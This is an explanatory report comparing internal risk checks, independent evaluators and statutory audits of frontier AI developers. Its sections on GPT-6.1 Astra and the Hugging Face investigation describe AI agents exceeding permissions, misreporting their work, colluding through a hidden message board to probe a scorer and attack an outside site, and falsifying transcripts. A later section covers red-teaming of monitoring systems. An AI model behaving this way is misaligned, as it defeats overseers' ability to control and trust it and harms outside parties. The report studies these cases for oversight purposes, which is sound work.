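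Anthropic has relied more on one person. Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough. If they concluded that a model was below a danger threshold, they had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic, choose their own successors and can elect some of the company's directors, but they cannot directly veto a model. In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer. If that officer counts as the person who monitors the risk, the Code's separation rule would bar one person from holding both jobs.

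### Effective challenge in banks

American bank regulators call what the second line is meant to provide "effective challenge". The term appears in their guidance on checking the statistical models that banks use, for example, to estimate how much they could lose on their loans. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced the original 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7. Both versions use the term, which the current one defines as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes.

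Effective challenge requires people with enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. A well-argued memo that everybody ignores does not qualify. At OpenAI, the last condition matters most, because the Safety Advisory Group can be expert and objective and still have its advice rejected.

Under the guidance, a company's organisation chart would also matter less, because the quality of a check depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank arranges its risk department. Internal auditors evaluate whether the whole process is rigorous and whether staff follow it, rather than repeating the check. Banks generally check a model before its first use. If an urgent business need requires earlier use, sound practice is to warn users and to limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

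Banking is an imperfect precedent, however. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. It is not enforceable, although regulators can act against unsafe practices caused by poor model management. It also defines model risk as the chance of adverse financial consequences. A bank that ignores those who challenge its models may lose its own money, which gives its managers a reason to listen, but when an AI developer ignores such challenges, much of the harm may fall on people with no connection to the company.

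### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after its researchers raised concerns. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but in internal tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also more deceptive, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026).

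This is the best recent evidence for internal checks. OpenAI's own staff found the problem, the company gave up a launch because of it, and the public heard why. OpenAI did this even though its competitor Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 six days earlier. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the delay a good decision in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026).

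Two things make the case less impressive. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is both a bad product and a dangerous one, so the safety staff and the sales staff had some of the same reasons to hold it back. The company was also under unusual pressure. Beaumont notes in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026) that it had paused the training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and that its announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted and only the risk managers opposed, at a time when the company was under less pressure.

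### Whether internal checkers can oppose management

Critics of internal checks object that everyone in the GPT-6.1 Astra episode answers to the same management. Jain is an OpenAI executive. Neither Rai nor Beaumont names a committee that made the decision, and it may just have been the leadership agreeing with its safety staff. The episode is good evidence that managers will sometimes stop their own product, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have stopped it if the managers had wanted to go ahead.

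Managers can also penalize employees who oppose them. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (2026), to the company's own oversight bodies. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to a CNBC report relayed by the Greek news site Reporter.

Schuett answers that the objection applies much more to the second line than to the third. Risk managers do work for management, so the model adds internal auditors who report to the board, which can replace the chief executive. Internal auditors can also be a contact point for whistleblowers, so a worried engineer can go to someone other than a manager. He concedes that senior managers can capture internal audit, and that auditors in other industries often side with management instead of monitoring it. He attributes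 this to how companies set up the function and whom they hire. That is plausible, and it means a developer can't claim much credit for having an internal audit team until outsiders know who appoints and can fire its head, and who sets its budget.

The answer also depends on a board that can use its power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Toner, removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Altman was back within days, and Toner left the board. The directors had the legal authority that the three lines model gives them, but it was not enough to overcome opposition from staff and investors. A board committee like the one the White House Accord calls for would face the same difficulty.

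Even a strong board might not be enough. The auditor's job is to make sure the directors know how much risk the company is taking, but they may still accept it. Toner doubts that companies in a race will think about risk as the public would like them to, and their directors are in the same race. If the board of a bank accepts too much risk, a regulator can step in. An AI developer's board could receive an accurate report from a fully independent internal auditor, decide that the danger to other people was worth it, and release the model.

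## The case for independent evaluators

There are two main arguments for bringing in outside specialists. First, an independent evaluator can tell the people in danger what it found. If a developer's board went ahead despite its own auditor's findings, those people might never learn of them. Second, outsiders find problems the developer didn't think to test for, because they had no part in building the system and bring different expertise.

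Independent evaluators can be judged by what they have found so far. METR, the nonprofit that tested Opus 5.5, has published more evaluation work than most. Since October 2025 it has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, attacked the systems that two developers use to monitor their own agents, and helped investigate a serious incident at OpenAI.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

The first of these reviews concerned sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued in 2025 that this risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions, so METR could see what the public version would leave out. METR agreed with the assessment.

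Anthropic made the same claim about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and METR again agreed, but with more criticisms. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR says Anthropic presented most of its evidence clearly but calls several of the supporting claims weak. METR was confident partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible evidence, but it depends on someone noticing and reporting incidents, which took months for the breaches that began in April.

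In May 2026 METR disagreed more openly with Anthropic. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR had access to non-public material, including some from an earlier review. It judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

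METR criticised the argument without claiming that the risk was high. METR (2026) also published an updated review, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and promised another if the final changes affected its opinions. The criticism probably had some influence on those changes. This is about the best example so far of an evaluator using its freedom to disagree in public.

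METR reviewed two sections of the August Risk Report and had very different access for each. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized METR's response as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

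Reviewers who have only the report can judge whether its claims support its conclusion, but have little chance to check whether the claims are true. If Anthropic had misjudged how well its monitoring worked, for example, Jurkovic and colleagues would probably have had to accept the mistake. Their agreement is some evidence that the conclusion is right, but much weaker evidence than a headline about an independent review would suggest.

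METR reviewed the section on automated research using a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR differed from Anthropic in thinking it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

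### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

The August review was part of METR's larger *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and drew on benchmark scores, staff interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system.

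Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, most of which it attributed to AI. Human researchers were still in control, and AI mainly assisted them. Anthropic's threshold of a sustained doubling therefore looks uncomfortably close. The results don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it, because the interval is wide and AI may not account for all of the acceleration.

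Employees who used the most capable internal model gave a much higher figure. On average, they thought AI made them around 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reported. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. For instance, staff may be writing code many times faster while the company waits for training runs to finish. But people may also overestimate how much a tool helps them, and a benchmark may miss some kinds of progress. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

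Other researchers can do little to check METR's work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the redactions make checking harder. He argued that publishing the details would be commercially damaging and would show rivals how to speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

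Without METR, the public would have had only Anthropic's own account of how fast its research was moving. METR judged the risk to be low, but its assessment covered the models of 15 July and didn't appear until 113 days later, about the usual time between major releases. By then Anthropic had finished training two more internal models.

METR also reviewed only part of the Risk Report. Neither of its August reviews covered the section on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month failure of its safeguards. During that time, 133 million chats with contractors ran without the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious disclosure in the report. A company can truthfully say that METR reviewed its risk report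 even if METR did not examine a serious problem disclosed in it.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI let three outsiders study how the agents behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR under contract. They published their findings on 26 August.

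OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, which asks an agent to break into a piece of software by exploiting a particular flaw. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data inside the target. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some discovered that they could communicate, and they set up a message board. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

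Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated to get its flag. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

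The agents organised themselves in large numbers to study how OpenAI was grading them, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. Hiding the answers better would therefore not be enough, because a developer would have to worry about similar behaviour in any test with an automated scorer.

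The investigators had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they questioned how it had assembled the data and pointed out that the data was incomplete. The extra time corrected at least one misunderstanding. The word "PHASEONE" appeared often in the agents' messages, and the team had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the work.

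Even in six days, three people could not read all of the roughly 1,300 extremely long transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they admit that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". This weakens some findings more than others. The total number of messages needs little interpretation, but the estimate that about 60% of the board's activity at the height of the attack concerned Hugging Face depends on how a person or a program judged what each message was about. The team's automated classifier was so bad at distinguishing two kinds of cheating that they combined the two.

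Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, though only on a small scale. So the investigators were using unreliable AI agents to read transcripts that other agents had sometimes tampered with. They probably could not have avoided this in six days, and they deserve credit for reporting it. But future investigators will probably have more material to read, so they will need better ways to check their own agents' work.

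The investigation left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, how OpenAI investigated the attack, and what it planned to fix. The public therefore got an independent account of what the agents did, but not of whether OpenAI handled it well. The team also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It writes that this influenced its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive conclusions. METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, so the pressure came from wanting to be invited back.

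METR wants such investigations to become routine. According to The Decoder, it has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. It proposes that companies track these incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. To find the causes, the researchers would need to run the models and analyse the training data. Transcripts show that hundreds of agents joined an attack, but the reason they were willing to may lie in how OpenAI trained them.

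### Attacking the monitoring systems

Developers use monitoring systems to detect misbehavior by their own agents, and much of their case for using powerful models internally depends on these systems. An evaluator can "red-team" a monitoring system by deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses before anyone else does. In March 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

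METR and Redwood Research ran a pilot of the same kind at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, and OpenAI gave the two access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but they worked under escort on OpenAI-issued devices that stayed in the building. CNA reported that they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI told the researchers that it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

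The two exercises are the strongest evidence that outsiders find what developers miss. OpenAI's engineers knew the system much better than the two outsiders did and could have attacked it at any time, but the outsiders still found new weaknesses in three weeks. This is perhaps partly because people who design a safeguard tend to test it against the attacks they designed it to stop.

The outsiders may have found these problems only because they had three weeks to look and nobody at the company did. A good internal red team with the same time might have found them too, and two cases can't rule this out. If this explanation is right, developers should hire more red-teamers of their own, but the public would still have a reason to want outside evaluators, because it would otherwise hear about such weaknesses only when a company chose to mention them.

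The findings also went out of date quickly, because the researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. Someone would have to repeat the assessment to find out whether the new parts are better and whether the patches work.

### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

A red-teamer who gets past a safeguard has proved that it can fail, but an evaluator who tests a model and sees no bad behaviour has proved much less, because the model may behave differently once people use it. Evaluators themselves make this criticism more often than anyone else. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report raised the possibility that a model can tell when it is being tested. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists another limitation, which is that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models get larger, in which case even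 an accurate test of this year's model could be a poor guide to the next one.

Models can outgrow the tests used to measure their abilities. METR is best known for measuring a model's "time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it declined to settle on one number and said that the figures it did give were not robust. This made the model harder to compare with its rivals, but a single number would have suggested more precision than METR had. A company launching its own product might have been more tempted to publish the most favorable figure.

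The usual reply to these problems is to rely less on tests. METR argued in January 2025 that testing models before release is not an adequate way to manage the risk, because they can be dangerous before the public gets them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the misalignment risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. A developer could not easily have done this, because its rivals would probably not have given it access to their systems.

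Evidence from real work partly avoids the problem that a model may recognise a test. An agent that misbehaves while doing its ordinary job has shown how it behaves in use, at least in that job. But this evidence depends on accurate records, and agents can falsify them. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as they protect other critical security systems.

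Some other limits come more from how developers treat evaluators than from the science. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to set minimum conditions through its standard, AEF-1. AEF-1 says how much time an evaluation often needs. METR had half that time with Opus 5.5, and SecureBio had a fifth of the AEF-1 figure with Astra. Evaluators could refuse such terms, but then the developer would probably release the model without any outside evaluation.

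Giving evaluators more time and access would create a new danger, because they would hold more of the developers' secrets. In August, METR disclosed two notable security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they got no sensitive information. But a nonprofit that holds internal data from several leading developers is an attractive target, and its security budget is probably smaller than any of theirs.

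Evaluators also choose much of what they examine and how they judge it. This lets them pursue unexpected findings, as Wijk and colleagues did when they asked what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. It also makes their conclusions hard to compare. METR called the February argument inadequate and the August risk low, but the two reviews covered different models and drew on different evidence, so a reader can't tell from the verdicts whether Anthropic's reasoning had improved. No one is required to act on evaluators' conclusions, either. METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed its early warning threshold, but Anthropic still decides whether it has.

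## The case for formal audits against a standard

An auditor has less freedom than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's reports. The auditor applies criteria set before the work starts, examines the systems and practices the parties have agreed to cover, and has to conclude whether the company met the criteria.

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before releasing it. An evaluator would run those tests on the latest model and report the scores. An auditor would go through the last few releases and check whether the promised tests took place before each release, and whether the person who approved the release had seen the results. An insurer who can't interpret a biology score can still use the auditor's conclusion. But a favorable conclusion shows only that the developer did what it promised, and the promise may have been too weak.

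### What an auditor of frontier AI would examine

Miles Brundage and colleagues have made the most detailed proposal for such audits. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes auditing. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could do some of the auditing, so they have an interest in demand for it.

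Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audits would cover intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. They would not cover slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

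The main argument of the proposal is that the auditor should examine the company as a whole. An audit can be right about the model it examined and still mislead people about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They describe four ways this could happen:

- The auditor examines the flagship product, but the company also runs internal models, previews for partners and special versions for particular customers, and one of these is more dangerous.
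- The company changes a filter, a tool or a system prompt after the audit, so the system in use is no longer the one the auditor tested.
- Each component is safe, but the components are dangerous in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when software links many of its actions together.
- The public service is secure but the model's weights are not, and a thief who has the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards.

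Anthropic ran contractor chats without its bioweapon filters. An auditor who tested only the public service could have found those filters working perfectly and missed the unfiltered chats. To avoid such errors, auditors would also have to look at how the company uses its computing hardware, who makes its safety decisions and what incentives those people have.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors in other industries already say how sure they are. They offer either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, and reasonable assurance requires more evidence. Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with the auditor relying less on the company's word at each higher level.

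| Level | Scope | Access | Duration | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system and the decisions about it | Programming interface to several versions, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | Months at least | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
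| AAL-3, high | In principle, everything the company does | All models, training data, relevant staff and safety decisions | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, including tests of the hardware for tampering | As AAL-3, with tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Continuous | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks |

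The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most at present. At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats a sample of the company's tests, checks that the audited model is the one customers use, and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. This can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but would probably miss a hidden training run.

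An AAL-3 auditor would account for the company's computing power and so should notice a large undisclosed run. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control for this level, and think it might be needed to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for frontier AI in general, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January they expected auditors to be ready for AAL-2 by the middle of 2026 but considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The largest developers could easily afford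 any of these, so a shortage of skilled auditors and companies' reluctance to open their records are probably bigger obstacles than money.

Brundage and colleagues' best example of existing practice is METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, which they count among the first AAL-1 audits. This is generous, because METR was judging whether an argument was convincing and had no agreed list of requirements to check it against. They admit that work at this level would not count as an audit by some other fields' standards, but they include it because outsiders learn more from it than from self-assessment. METR's later assessment of Anthropic's research speed, which drew on staff interviews, looks closer to AAL-2 in its methods, although it addressed a single question.

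The levels also address what accountants call the expectations gap. The public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less. An auditor who states "AAL-1" on the first page tells readers that the company could have deceived them. Readers may still miss this, since the company's press release could say only that it had passed an independent audit.

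### Checking a developer against its own framework

The easiest criteria to find are those a developer has already published. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), by Aidan Homewood and colleagues, examines how an outside reviewer could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. It covers who could conduct the review, what the reviewer could look at, how to judge compliance, what to publish, how the findings should affect the company's decisions, and when to do the review. For each question, it offers options from minimal to comprehensive.

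A reviewer checking OpenAI against its Preparedness Framework, for example, could use dated records to establish whether the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation before a launch and whether the safeguards it recommended were running. The framework also requires those safeguards to be "sufficient", but that is a judgement, and the reviewer would need expertise and probably new tests to challenge it.

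In version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2024, Anthropic promised an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had kept its main procedural commitments. When it introduced that version, it also reported some lapses it had found itself, including a set of evaluations that it finished three days late. That lapse was harmless, but it shows that checking a company against its commitments can produce concrete findings, which people can agree on even if they disagree about AI risk.

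Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews to improve compliance and give people inside and outside the company some assurance, but also to add costs and security risks, and they say the reviews could damage the company's reputation. A more basic weakness is that a developer can pass by promising less. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, its framework became easier to comply with, and a reviewer would have found no violation in a decision to continue that the older version might have forbidden. Compliance reviews are therefore more useful when the reviewer also reports how the framework has changed since the last review.

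### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and the audits start on 1 January 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

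Under the revenue test, a company with hardly any customers could train a very dangerous model without Illinois requiring an audit. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence as a frontier developer that does not put selling its systems first.

Each year, a covered developer must hire an independent third-party auditor with demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied or materially deviated. The report, which the lead auditor signs, also covers the company's internal controls and governance, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the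 redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

A company that fails to follow its own framework violates the Act, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An auditor who reports a material deviation would therefore give the state evidence for a penalty. Independent evaluators have no such legal backing, which is perhaps the best argument for a statutory audit. Enforcement depends on the attorney general, though, because nobody else can sue under the Act.

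The audit covers less than some headlines suggest. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations and of the internal controls for meeting them. But another firm, DLA Piper (2026), quotes wording that limits the audit to the section on frontier AI frameworks. On that reading, an auditor does not have to check whether the company reported its safety incidents on time, which is a separate duty.

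The framework deals only with catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon. Emotional dependence on chatbots, one of the four areas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine, falls outside this definition.

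Illinois also lets the developer set its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, so the auditor will mostly conduct the kind of compliance review that Homewood and colleagues described. Skadden notes that the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have general standards for conducting audits, but there is no equivalent standard for how much testing of a frontier model is enough, so an audit might satisfy the law whether it took a few weeks or a year.

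An annual audit in Illinois, like one inside a company, will usually cover models that the company has since replaced, though the people and procedures behind them may be much the same. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking governance and safety culture once or twice a year, but want automated monitoring of the system's day-to-day behavior.

### California regulates the auditors

In September 2026 California adopted two laws about auditors, and neither obliges a developer to hire one. SB 813 creates a state designation, "independent verification organisation" (IVO), for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write the criteria, the application process and the procedure for suspending an organisation by 1 January 2028, and it binds any organisation that accepts the designation. The final text, in GovBuddy's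 *SB 813* (2026), states explicitly that no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in the state. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

A developer might hire an IVO anyway, for the sake of its customers or in case of a lawsuit. If someone claims that an AI system harmed them, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. This incentive is modest but sensible, because a court can still question the quality of the audit.

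The public may learn little from the arrangement. An IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and changes in governance, but the law does not require it to include what it found at any company.

AB 1405 applies to a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checked a developer's controls for SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, would probably have to register.

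Registered auditors must disclose which standards they use, keep their records for at least ten years, and follow rules on independence. People can report auditors' misconduct to the state. Audit reports must list anything within the scope of the audit that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. This reporting rule is one of the most useful in the three laws, because a reader could learn that an auditor had approved a company's safeguards without seeing its internal models. However, the report goes to the company, and the law's list of requirements for it does not include publication.

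Registration also requires little of auditors. An auditor supplies contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of its services and a document on its procedures. The state has to say prominently that it does not endorse anyone on the list. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, but it does not have to inspect audits routinely to find violations.

Illinois requires an audit but has no list of approved auditors, while California will have two lists but does not require frontier developers to be audited. A company could choose a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit, and customers might come to expect that.

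### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies can already pay an outside body to certify them against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in 2023. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation governs its use or development of AI. The standard requires the organisation to assess risks, consider how its AI systems affect people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The certification body examines the management system and, if it conforms, issues a certificate, normally for three years with a smaller check each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

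The certificate is evidence that an outside auditor looked for these procedures and found them in operation in the part of the business it covers. This is useful to a customer choosing between two unknown suppliers. The certificate also shows that auditors can check a company's AI governance against a common set of requirements.

Certification against the standard does not show that any particular model is safe. The standard has to suit a hospital that buys a scheduling tool as well as a company that trains frontier models, so it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. It sets no limit on what a model may be able to do and no minimum for how hard testers must try to get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic had been certified for over a year when the first of its misconfigured evaluations led to a break-in at a real organisation. This doesn't mean the certification body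 made a mistake, because its job was to check that the company had a process for assessing risk, not to check every test environment.

### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is a rare case in which a government required audits of algorithms and other people then counted the results, though it covers hiring software rather than frontier models. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Employers may use an automated tool to screen job candidates, or employees for promotion, only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

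The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest share for any group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. Two competent auditors with the same data should get the same number. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and still comply.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues studied whether employers published the required documents. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit that the students could find.

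The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, believes its tool is exempt or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer whose tool scored badly also has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it.

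New York City did little to check whether companies complied with the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces it. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

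Critics can fairly cite this record against audit laws, but the failure had little to do with auditing methods. Companies decided whether the law covered them, and the authority hardly checked. Illinois has dealt better with coverage. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue leave less room for interpretation, and large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that do. The list may have only a handful of names, so a missing audit report should be obvious. But the Illinois law repeats New York's other weakness by telling the auditor what to examine while letting the company decide what result is good enough.

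### Auditing without an agreed standard

Opponents of these laws say they come too early. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce made this argument against AB 1405, telling legislators that AI auditing had no objective standards, Citizen Portal reported. She warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". The final law partly addresses this objection by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

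Brundage and colleagues agree that no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI is universally accepted or sufficiently detailed. They also acknowledge that existing regulation mostly requires a company to have some safety policy, with few requirements for its content. They argue that auditors can still start with existing regulations, international standards, good industry practice and the company's own commitments, and that experts would write criteria for risks that none of these cover. The goals of an audit should stay fixed while the methods change, because a detailed test could be obsolete within months and a company could learn to pass it without becoming safer.

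In reply, Brown proposes using the accountants' assurance standard, which works for any subject if the criteria are suitable. Under the standard, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

These tests show where the objection holds. The claim "The company ran its listed tests before each release" passes all five, as does a requirement that only named staff can copy the model's weights. A developer's own framework, taken as a whole, is less certain to pass. It may be incomplete because the company left out a serious risk, or not neutral because the company worded a threshold to suit itself. "The risk of catastrophe is low" fails on reliability, since two honest experts with the same evidence could disagree about whether it is true. METR and Anthropic disagreed in this way about whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion on automated research.

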